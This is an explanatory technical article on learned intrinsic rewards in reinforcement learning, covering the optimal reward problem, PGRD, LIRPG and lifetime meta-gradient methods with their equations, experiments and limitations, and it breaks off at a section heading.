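# Learned intrinsic rewards in deep reinforcement learning: the work of Satinder Singh and collaborators

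## Why an agent might be given a different reward from its designer's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Ordinarily the designer writes one reward function and uses it both to train the agent and to judge its performance. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and his collaborators studied what happens when the designer trains the agent on one reward and judges it by another. An agent trained this way often does better by the designer's measure than an agent trained on that measure directly.

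The work began in 2009 with searches through long lists of candidate rewards in small grid worlds. It led to neural networks that learn a reward by gradient ascent. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh trained such a network alongside an agent on a single task. In 2020, they and their colleagues learned rewards across thousands of simulated training runs.

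The extrinsic reward defines the task, and the designer judges the agent by it; older papers call it "fitness" or "objective reward". An intrinsic reward arises inside the agent and is used to train it. The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where Harlow used it in 1950 to describe rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Many AI papers use "intrinsic reward" for a curiosity bonus that a researcher writes by hand, but in the work of Singh's group it is a function found by search or learning.

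### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each action a probability in each state, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. A value function is the agent's forecast of return from a given state, or from a given state and action. Value differs from reward. A square next to food may carry no reward but still have a high value, because the food is one step away. The agent learns its values from experience, whereas the reward function is normally fixed before learning starts.

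Some agents learn values and act on them. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of forecasts for every state and action and mostly takes the action with the highest entry. Policy gradient methods adjust $\theta$ directly. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big]$$

A step in this direction makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. The agent's lifetime is its whole training run.

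### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, yet an animal's brain produces reward signals for eating, for exploring and for play. The three researchers proposed to treat the reward function as something to optimise: given an agent that learns in a particular way, and given a measure of success over its whole life, find the reward that makes it most successful. A longer treatment followed in 2010 from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with the definition

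$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $R_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $P$ is a distribution over environments $M$, $h$ is the history of one lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. To score a candidate $r$, the designer gives the agent $r$ as its reward, lets it learn for a lifetime in each of many environments drawn at random from $P$, and averages the resulting fitness. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average. It depends on the agent, so changing the learning rate, memory or length of life may change which reward is optimal.

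If the extrinsic reward is itself one of the candidates, $r^*$ achieves at least as much average fitness over the chosen distribution of environments, because it is the candidate with the highest average. It can still do worse than the extrinsic reward in a single environment. The guarantee also holds only for the true maximiser, which a practical search only approximates.

### Boxes and water

The 2009 and 2010 papers report an experiment called Boxes. The world is a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls and a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. The box is then fully open and the food is gone. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time.

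The agents were Q-learners that began each life with a nearly blank Q-table. Candidate rewards could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, but not on location. The researchers limited reward values to discrete levels between −1 and 1 and simulated lifetimes under all 54,000 resulting reward functions. In the "constant" condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the "step" condition, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in the first half under any reward function.

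These are the winning rewards, beside the best versions of the extrinsic reward, which may use only two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else:

| Agent and boxes | Constant, best reward | Constant, best extrinsic | Step, best reward | Step, best extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
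| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward is negative whenever the agent is hungry: −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. This difference is enough to make the agent keep opening boxes through the 10,000 steps without food, and so it learns how to get to them. When food appears, it eats at close to its full rate from the start, while an agent trained on the extrinsic reward has yet to learn that opening a box leads to food. The best reward also leads agents to run back and forth between the two boxes, which is the better strategy because an open box takes ten steps on average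 to close and the walk to the other one is usually shorter. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward mostly wait beside one box.

The bonus for opening could also be too large. With some candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open more of the time than they did with the winning reward, but ate less. The researchers had put the state of the boxes into the candidate rewards, so the search was likely to select a reward that used it. The search contributed the size of the bonus, which would have been hard to guess from the rules of the game.

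In Singh and colleagues' interpretation, the reward function captures the fact that food comes from opening boxes, which is true in every environment, while the agent's value table stores where the boxes are in its current environment. They also concluded that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, since rewards for eating and for opening boxes both serve fitness, though eating does so more directly.

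In the companion 2009 experiment, Hungry-Thirsty, the agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. Among 3,240 reward functions, fitness was highest when the agent's reward was 0.04 lower per step when it was thirsty than when it was not, even though drinking itself added no fitness.

### Why only bounded agents gain

An agent with unlimited computation, memory and experience would find the policy with the highest extrinsic return if it were trained on the extrinsic reward, so no other reward could do better. A different reward can help only by compensating for the limits that keep an agent from finding that policy. In Boxes, the main limit was the agent's short lifetime.

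Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the argument by varying how many steps ahead an agent planned. The agent moved in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. From the worst position, the agent had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. The candidate rewards combined the extrinsic reward with a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in that state. At depth zero the agent acted at random whatever its reward, and at depth eight or more the extrinsic reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some of them it let the agent match or beat one that planned two steps further using the extrinsic reward alone.

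Other limitations had larger effects. When Singh and colleagues let the agent see the worm only if both were on the same square, an agent with the extrinsic reward ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. Its model of the world wrongly treated what the agent could see as the whole state, so the model predicted food where food had been before and the agent got stuck. An agent moving at random ate 60.5 worms. An agent with the best reward in the search, which had a weight of 0.989 on the recency bonus and 0.147 on eating, ate 408.7.

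The optimal reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes a grid world where a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps, the best reward function penalised worms and favoured fish. An agent whose reward kept the designer's ordering did not gain from fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

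This distinguishes the optimal reward problem from reward shaping, an older technique for speeding up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a class of additions to a reward, built from differences in a "potential" between states, that leave the optimal policy unchanged. Leaving it unchanged protects an agent that will eventually reach the optimal policy, but is much less useful to one that never will. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of such additions fades during learning, whereas the agent searching for the hidden worm needed to keep exploring for its whole life.

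### From exhaustive search to gradients

Trying every candidate reward function works when the reward depends on a handful of features, and researchers still do it in small worlds. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) evaluates 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, with 300 simulated lifetimes per function, or more than 90 million lifetimes per environment. A reward computed by a neural network has far too many parameters for an exhaustive search.

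Later in 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with a method they called Policy Gradient for Reward Design, or PGRD. It applies to agents that plan. Such an agent holds a model $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of how actions change the state, and it scores each action by looking $d$ steps ahead. With a reward $r_\eta$ that has adjustable parameters $\eta$, the score is

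$$Q^{d}_\eta(s,a)=r_\eta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q^{d-1}_\eta(s',b),\qquad Q^0_\eta=r_\eta$$

The agent then picks actions at random, with a strong preference for high scores. Since a fixed calculation leads from reward to behaviour, the reward parameters are in effect policy parameters, and a policy gradient method can train them. The one new ingredient is the derivative of the score. Where the planner takes a maximum, the derivative follows the winning action $b^*$:

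$$\nabla_\eta Q^{d}_\eta(s,a)=\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}_\eta(s',b^*)$$

This recursion has the same structure as planning, so the agent can compute the two together. PGRD multiplies the result into an ordinary policy gradient that counts only extrinsic rewards. The planner maximizes $r_\eta$, while PGRD adjusts $\eta$ to increase the extrinsic return. The method needs one lifetime instead of thousands, but it loses the guarantee that came with the exact maximum, because gradient ascent typically converges to a local optimum.

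In the corridor world, now with food at most six steps away, planners of every depth below six did better when PGRD adapted their reward than when they kept the extrinsic one. Sorg and colleagues also gave the agent a false model with no walls between the corridors. With a separate reward parameter for each observation and action, the learned reward compensated for the model's errors and PGRD still reached optimal performance, though learning took more than ten times as long. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) extended PGRD to Atari games in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, using a convolutional network to compute a reward bonus from screen images. The bonus significantly improved the planner's score in 18 of 25 games.

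### Does a better reward repay the search?

Evaluating the 54,000 candidate rewards in Boxes took a great deal of computation, which the fitness comparison leaves out. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by distinguishing weak from strong mitigation. Weak mitigation means that some reward makes the limited agent do better than the extrinsic reward does, however much computation it takes to find. Strong mitigation means that, with the same fixed resources, an agent that uses some of them to learn a reward does better than the best agent that uses all of them to choose actions.

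The agents had limited processor time for each decision. In a small foraging world, agents that learned a reward outperformed conventional ones when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time than that, it was better to plan more deeply, and at depth 11 the conventional planner was optimal. In the board game Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest settings. Reward-learning agents still played better than conventional ones given the same time per decision, because they needed fewer and shallower simulated games to choose good moves.

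Strong mitigation occurs within a range of budgets that has to be found by experiment. Bratman and colleagues add that weak mitigation can also be worthwhile if the designer uses the reward for long enough to justify the computation needed to find it. It therefore matters whether a reward found for one agent or environment still works in another.

### An objective known in advance

All of this work takes the extrinsic reward as given and correct. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, but he gives an example where they may not. Someone who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing may find it driving on the hard shoulder, because the reward does not penalise that. Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning address the earlier problem of finding out what the designer wants. The first infers a reward from a person's behaviour,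 and the second from a person's answers to questions.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, go further and treat the reward a designer writes down only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. The optimal reward problem does not protect against flaws in the written extrinsic reward, because that reward is its outer objective. If the reward is flawed, a better solution to the problem yields an agent that exploits the flaw more effectively.

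Simple tasks can also lead to flawed rewards. Earlier research found that practitioners struggle to design rewards even in the Hungry-Thirsty world, so *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a modified version of it to study how they choose rewards on someone else's behalf.

### Agents that learn

By 2018 there were two ways to solve the optimal reward problem. Exhaustive search worked for agents that learn, such as the Q-learners in Boxes, but was limited to a few reward features. PGRD could train a large neural network, but only if the agent was a planner, whose behaviour is computed from its reward by a fixed procedure.

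In a learning agent, changing the agent's reward affects extrinsic reward less directly. The change alters the next update to the policy parameters $\theta$, and the updated policy then takes different actions, which bring in more or less extrinsic reward. Improving the reward by gradient ascent therefore requires tracing its influence through the learning process. Zheng and colleagues called this "a big open challenge" and added that the agent would also have to learn its reward fast enough for it to help within the same training run.

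## LIRPG, a reward learned alongside the policy on a single task

Zheng and colleagues proposed the algorithm LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient). The agent contains a policy network with parameters $\theta$ and a second neural network, with parameters $\eta$, that takes a state and an action and outputs an intrinsic reward $r^{in}_\eta(s,a)$. Both networks start with random parameters and learn during the same training run.

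### The two updates

The agent plays an episode and updates its policy on the extrinsic reward plus $\lambda$ times the intrinsic reward:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\sum_t G^{ex+in}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad G^{ex+in}_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\big(r^{ex}_i+\lambda\, r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient step of size $\alpha$ with a modified reward. The algorithm then changes $\eta$ in the direction that would have increased the new policy $\theta'$'s extrinsic reward. The objective for $\eta$ excludes intrinsic reward, so outputting larger intrinsic rewards does not in itself improve the objective.

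The reward parameters affect the extrinsic return $J^{ex}$ only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta\theta'$ describes how the intrinsic reward altered the policy update. LIRPG treats the old parameters $\theta$ as fixed, and the extrinsic rewards do not depend on $\eta$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_t\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

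The factor $\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}$ is the policy gradient of the new policy on extrinsic reward alone. Estimating it directly would take another episode, played with $\theta'$, for every update. Zheng and colleagues reuse the first episode and correct for the mismatch by importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to estimate an average under another:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\approx\sum_t G^{ex}_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

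An action that the new policy takes twice as often as the old one gets twice the weight. The correction reweights each action separately and ignores changes in which states the agent reaches, so it is accurate only while $\theta'$ stays close to $\theta$.

The product of the two factors points toward a higher intrinsic reward for an action if making that action and the ones before it more probable would increase the extrinsic return. The agent takes a step of size $\beta$ in this direction and plays the next episode with the new $\theta$ and $\eta$.

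### A two-step example

Suppose an episode consists of two decisions, each between "go" and "stay". Each decision has its own parameter, a logit $\theta$, and the agent goes with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. Set $\alpha=\lambda=\gamma=1$, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the intrinsic rewards for going at the first and second decision, both initially 0. In the first episode the agent goes twice and receives extrinsic rewards of 0 and then 1.

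The return from each decision onward is 1, and the derivative of $\log\sigma(\theta)$ at 0 is 0.5. Each logit therefore moves to 0.5, which raises each probability of going to about 0.62.

The intrinsic reward $\eta_1$ enters only the return from the first decision, so one extra unit of it would have moved the first logit by a further 0.5. The reward $\eta_2$ enters both returns, so an extra unit would have moved both logits by 0.5. At a logit of 0.5 the slope of $\sigma$ is $0.622\times0.378=0.235$, and dividing by the old probability of 0.5 gives an extrinsic gradient of 0.47 for each logit. The meta-gradients, meaning the derivatives of extrinsic return with respect to the intrinsic rewards, are then

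$$\frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial\eta_1}=0.47\times0.5=0.235,\qquad \frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial\eta_2}=0.47\times0.5+0.47\times0.5=0.47$$

With $\beta=1$, the intrinsic rewards become 0.235 and 0.47, so the first action now earns a reward even though it brought no extrinsic one. If the agent goes twice again in the next episode, its logits reach 1.14 and 1.06. With extrinsic reward alone, both would have reached 0.88.

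The calculation would also give 0.235 if the first decision did not affect the extrinsic reward. If the second gradient used a separate episode, this false credit would cancel on average, because the agent would receive the reward equally often after going and after staying. This bare version reuses the same episode, which prevents the cancellation. Zheng and colleagues' full agents largely restore the cancellation by subtracting a value network's forecast of extrinsic return from the actual return, as actor-critic methods do.

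### A concurrent method that learns the discount

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same chain rule to the discount factor and to a bootstrapping parameter, which sets how much the agent relies on its own value forecasts instead of observed rewards. Their method learns these two numbers, whereas LIRPG learns a function of state and action. Zheng and colleagues presented this dependence on state as an advantage, but in Xu and colleagues' preliminary experiments, letting the two parameters vary by state brought no significant benefit.

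Xu and colleagues criticised LIRPG for using the same samples to update the policy and to check the update, because this correlates the noise in the two steps. Their method checks each update on different experience. To save data, their large runs used every trajectory both to update the policy and to check updates made from other trajectories.

They also pointed out that LIRPG's policy and value networks receive no information about the current reward parameters. When the definition of return changes during training, a value network may keep predicting the old return. Xu and colleagues addressed this by giving their networks the current discount as an input. Across 57 Atari games, their agent's median score was 183% of a human player's without this input and 267.9% with it, compared with 211.9% for an agent with a fixed discount. Learning the bootstrapping parameter as well raised the score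 to 292.9%. A reward network has far too many parameters to be supplied as an input the way a discount can.

### Results on Atari and MuJoCo

On Atari games, Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method with a value network. The reward network received the same four screen images as the policy and output a reward between −1 and 1 for each possible action. The researchers chose 15 games on which A2C was known to do well but could still improve, and trained each agent five times for 50 million steps.

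They compared LIRPG with plain A2C and with two versions that had hand-designed bonuses. One received a constant "live bonus" of 0.01 per step, which encourages the agent to stay alive. The other used pixel-SimHash, which rewards the agent for reaching screens it has rarely seen. Gains are in score, scaled by human performance:

| Compared with | Games where LIRPG did better | Median gain | Range |
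|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 15 of 15 | 14% | 2% to 189% |
| A2C with live bonus | 13 of 15 | 6% | −11% to 179% |
| A2C with pixel-SimHash | 14 of 15, with one tie | 7% | 0% to 62% |

LIRPG beat plain A2C by more than 10% on nine games. UpNDown showed the largest gain in every comparison. On Asterix, LIRPG's trained reward network improved on plain A2C by 44% but scored 7% lower than a well-chosen constant bonus.

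The second set of experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of simulated bodies. The agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. To make the tasks harder, the researchers gave the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps, while the intrinsic reward arrived at every step. Over ten runs of a million steps each, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four of the five bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid) and did worse on Ant. LIRPG also beat the live bonus on four bodies and matched it on HalfCheetah.

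Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, so the extrinsic reward affected the policy only through $\eta$. Compared with the mixed reward, performance was similar on three simulated robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward therefore contained enough information about the task to train the policy. A live bonus could not replace the extrinsic reward, because it does not reward moving forward. In the mixed runs, however, the researchers had multiplied the extrinsic reward by 0.01 and given the intrinsic reward a weight of 1, so the policy may already have been learning mainly from the intrinsic reward.

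### How far the experiments support the method

On Atari, the researchers tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of $\xi$, a weight that balances the training of the reward network against that of its value network. They plotted the best result for each game, while plain A2C kept its default settings. The highest of up to 24 noisy averages will tend to exceed a single average even if the learned reward does nothing, so the gains of 2% to 5% on five games are weak evidence that it helps. Picking the best result is much less likely to explain the 189% gain on UpNDown.

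The choice of a fixed discount made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Raising the baseline's discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 increased its median score from 144.4% to 211.9%, nearly as much as the further gain from learning both parameters.

The MuJoCo comparison is fairer because LIRPG used the same settings for all five bodies, while the live bonus was set to the best of four values for each. Still, the artificial delay in rewards favours any method that can supply a reward at every step.

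A more basic limitation is that LIRPG looks only one policy update ahead. On Atari, Zheng and colleagues based each update on five steps of play from each of 16 parallel copies of the agent. The meta-gradient measures how the intrinsic reward changed that update, and it captures later benefits only through a value forecast. LIRPG could not have learned to reward opening boxes during the 10,000 steps without food in the Boxes experiment, because its meta-gradient depends on extrinsic reward and there was none.

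Differentiating through several updates lengthens the horizon. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work in which this improved performance, though most methods that learn within one lifetime used a single update. According to *One Step at a Time* (2021), the longer calculation is more accurate on average but noisier.

It is also unclear what the Atari rewards encoded. Zheng and colleagues took the policy and reward network from one good run of each game, stopped all learning and recorded 100,000 steps of play. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied widely during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. Agents chose actions with a higher average reward more often, as expected of a policy trained on that reward. These averages do not show which situations raised or lowered the reward, or why.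 The researchers also did not give a finished reward network to a new agent, which would have shown whether it was useful apart from the policy it was trained with.

### One term of a fuller gradient

Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, described the method as two nested problems. The policy maximizes intrinsic reward in the inner problem, and the reward parameters maximize the resulting policy's extrinsic return in the outer one. Hyperparameter tuning has the same structure, because a model minimizes its training loss and the experimenter picks the setting that gives the lowest loss on separate validation data.

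Write the policy update as $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,g(\theta_k,\eta)$, where $g$ is the policy gradient under the intrinsic reward. The full derivative of extrinsic return is then

$$\frac{dJ^{ex}}{d\eta}=\frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial\eta}+\frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial\theta_{k+1}}\left[\alpha\frac{\partial g}{\partial\eta}+\Big(I+\alpha\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta}\right]$$

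The term $\partial J^{ex}/\partial\eta$ is nonzero only if the policy takes the reward parameters as an input, so that changing the reward changes behaviour before any learning happens. The term containing $d\theta_k/d\eta$ accounts for the reward's influence on all earlier updates. LIRPG's policy has no such input and the algorithm omits the effect of earlier updates, so only the part of $\partial g/\partial\eta$ that comes from changing the rewards in the current update remains. Xu and colleagues' Atari agent also omitted the effect of earlier updates.

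Zhang and colleagues built a policy that takes the reward parameters as an input. They fed the weights from the reward network's last layer into the policy's final layer to scale and shift its activity. The policy can then learn to respond to a range of nearby reward functions, and the algorithm can improve the reward using $\partial J^{ex}/\partial\eta$ alone, without differentiating through a policy update.

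They tested this method against PPO and LIRPG on MuJoCo tasks with the usual reward at every step and five runs per task. It sometimes learned more slowly at first, but its final performance was consistently better than that of both. LIRPG, run with Zheng and colleagues' own code, did not improve on PPO's final performance and was at times unstable. In a further test on Hopper, the direct term alone did better than LIRPG's term or a combination that included both.

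This result limits what one can conclude from the 2018 MuJoCo experiments. The learned reward helped when extrinsic rewards came in lumps but not when they came at every step, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. They avoided the delayed tasks because a lump sum at regular intervals is unlike a sparse reward, which usually comes only after progress. Their comparison does not isolate the choice of gradient, because their method, unlike LIRPG, also trains the intrinsic rewards to add up to roughly the same total as the extrinsic rewards over each stretch of play.

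### Later methods

When extrinsic reward is very sparse, LIRPG can't learn anything until the agent finds some. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze's doctoral thesis (2024), addresses this with ExploRS, which adds a bonus for rarely visited states to the learned reward. Devidze analyses a corridor in which the agent starts $n_1$ squares from a reward at the right end and $n_2$ squares from an empty left end. A simplified learner needs at least $2^{n_1-1}$ steps on average to find the best policy, either with no added reward or with a learned reward alone. It needs $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ steps with the exploration bonus alone, and at most $n_1+n_2+2$ with both the bonus and the learned reward. For the corridor in Devidze's experiments, with $n_1=20$ and $n_2=40$, these figures are 524,288, 1,240 and 62 steps.

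Devidze also removes the need to differentiate through the learner. The reward update is the one that would suit a simple policy gradient learner with a separate parameter for every state and action:

$$\Delta\eta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mu(s,a)\,A^{ex}(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta\Big(r^{in}_\eta(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,r^{in}_\eta(s,b)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $A^{ex}(s,a)$ is how much more extrinsic return that action brings than the policy's average in the same state. Actions that do better than average gain intrinsic reward relative to the alternatives. The update requires only a record of the agent's behaviour, so it also works with Q-learning. However, the reward no longer adapts to how the actual agent learns, even though the optimal reward depends on it.

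In small navigation tasks, ExploRS learned better than agents with only a learned reward or only a bonus. Some of the tasks included a distracting reward of 0.01, where agents without the bonus could fail or learn a poor policy. These experiments provide little evidence about LIRPG itself, because Devidze's version did not use the original meta-gradient.

LIRPG is still used as a component. A multi-agent experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines it with a novelty bonus on top of PPO. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also sends extrinsic gradients back through a learning process, but uses them to improve a base policy instead of to learn an intrinsic reward. It trains a separate exploratory policy on each of several predefined intrinsic rewards, then updates the shared base policy with the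 extrinsic gradients of those policies.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that adapt guidance during training. LIRPG belongs to a family that adjusts the added reward according to measured extrinsic return. These methods can detect when an added reward does harm, but none in the review also guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma treats this as a gap in the literature rather than proof that the two properties are incompatible. For a bounded agent, as in the worm-and-fish example, lacking this guarantee may do no harm. Bahrpeyma is also concerned about the computation that the additional level of optimization requires.

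Much recent theory of nested reinforcement learning studies a "leader" that influences what a "follower" learns. The leader improves its choices with a hypergradient, a derivative that accounts for the follower's response. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) compute one for a follower whose reward and internal workings are hidden. The leader watches the follower's behaviour and infers its reward by inverse reinforcement learning. Many rewards, differing by a potential of the kind used in reward shaping, fit the same behaviour in a single environment but give different hypergradients. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, for rewards linear in known features, combining estimates from sufficiently varied environments removes this error. Their leader changes the environment's dynamics, not the follower's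 reward, so the method does not replace LIRPG, but it shows that a leader can estimate such a derivative for a learner it cannot inspect.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) considers a follower trained on a reward with adjustable parameters, and evaluates those parameters by the policy that is optimal for that reward. This assumes that the follower finishes learning, which a bounded agent may never do. LIRPG instead evaluates a reward by its effect on the next update, a much shorter period than the whole lifetime considered in the optimal reward problem.

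## A reward learned over many lifetimes, and what it came to encode

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues went back to judging a reward by how an agent performs over its whole lifetime. Their algorithm simulates thousands of lifetimes and adjusts a single reward network across all of them. The co-authors included Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, who had criticised LIRPG two years earlier.

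### What changed from LIRPG

Each simulated lifetime starts with a randomly initialised policy and a task sampled from a distribution. At the end of the lifetime, the algorithm discards the policy and keeps the reward network, so only the reward can carry what was learned to the next agent. LIRPG, by contrast, trained one policy and one reward network together on a single task.

The policy now trains on intrinsic reward alone, as it did in some of the 2018 MuJoCo runs.

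The reward network is also recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal state from step to step. It outputs one number each time the agent arrives in a new state. This number can depend on every state, action, extrinsic reward and episode ending since the lifetime began, whereas LIRPG's network used only the current state and action. The reward network can therefore give a different reward when the agent tries the same object again. The policy network has no such memory, so the agent can carry information between episodes only through changes to the policy's parameters.

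Finally, the objective is extrinsic reward over the lifetime instead of over an episode:

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim\Theta,\,M\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p_\eta(h\mid\theta_0,M)}\big[G^{life}\big],\qquad G^{life}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\,r^{ex}_t$$

Here $\Theta$ is the distribution of initial policies, $P$ the distribution of tasks, $h$ the history of one lifetime and $L$ its length in steps. This is the optimal reward problem of 2010, with lifetime return as the fitness function and a neural network replacing the list of candidate reward functions.

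### The meta-gradient and the lifetime value function

The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G^{life}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\Big]$$

where $G^{life}_t$ is the extrinsic return from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime. The product of the first two factors is an ordinary policy gradient. The last factor comes from the same chain rule as in LIRPG, but it now covers all the updates that produced $\theta_t$, not just the latest one. The algorithm also tests each updated policy on the next stretch of play, whereas LIRPG reused the data from which the policy had just learned.

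Computing $\nabla_\eta\theta_t$ in full would require keeping every update of a lifetime in memory. Agents update their policies every 4 to 16 steps, depending on the world, and the longest lifetimes can contain more than 31,000 updates. Zheng and colleagues therefore trace the reward's influence through $N=5$ updates, adjust $\eta$, and then continue the same lifetime.

Five updates can span as few as 20 steps of play, which is too short to show whether exploring was worthwhile. A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, fills in the rest. It reads the same history as the reward network and forecasts the extrinsic reward still to come in the lifetime:

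$$G^{life}_t\approx\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\,r^{ex}_{t+k}+\gamma^n\,V_\phi(h_{t+n})$$

The network learns by moving each forecast toward the rewards that followed plus its own later forecast. Suppose an agent tries an object of unknown value. If agents that have tried the object later earn more on average than agents that have not, the network learns to forecast higher rewards once the object has been tried, and the action gets credit for the information it produced.

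The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The "lifetime" return therefore covers dozens of episodes in worlds where episodes last at most 10 steps, but may cover only a few where they can last 100 steps.

Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, averaged their meta-gradients and updated the reward network 200,000 times. Even if every episode had run to its time limit, training would have covered about 2,000 complete lifetimes in the world with the longest lifetimes and about 500,000 in the one with the shortest.

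### Bias from looking five updates ahead

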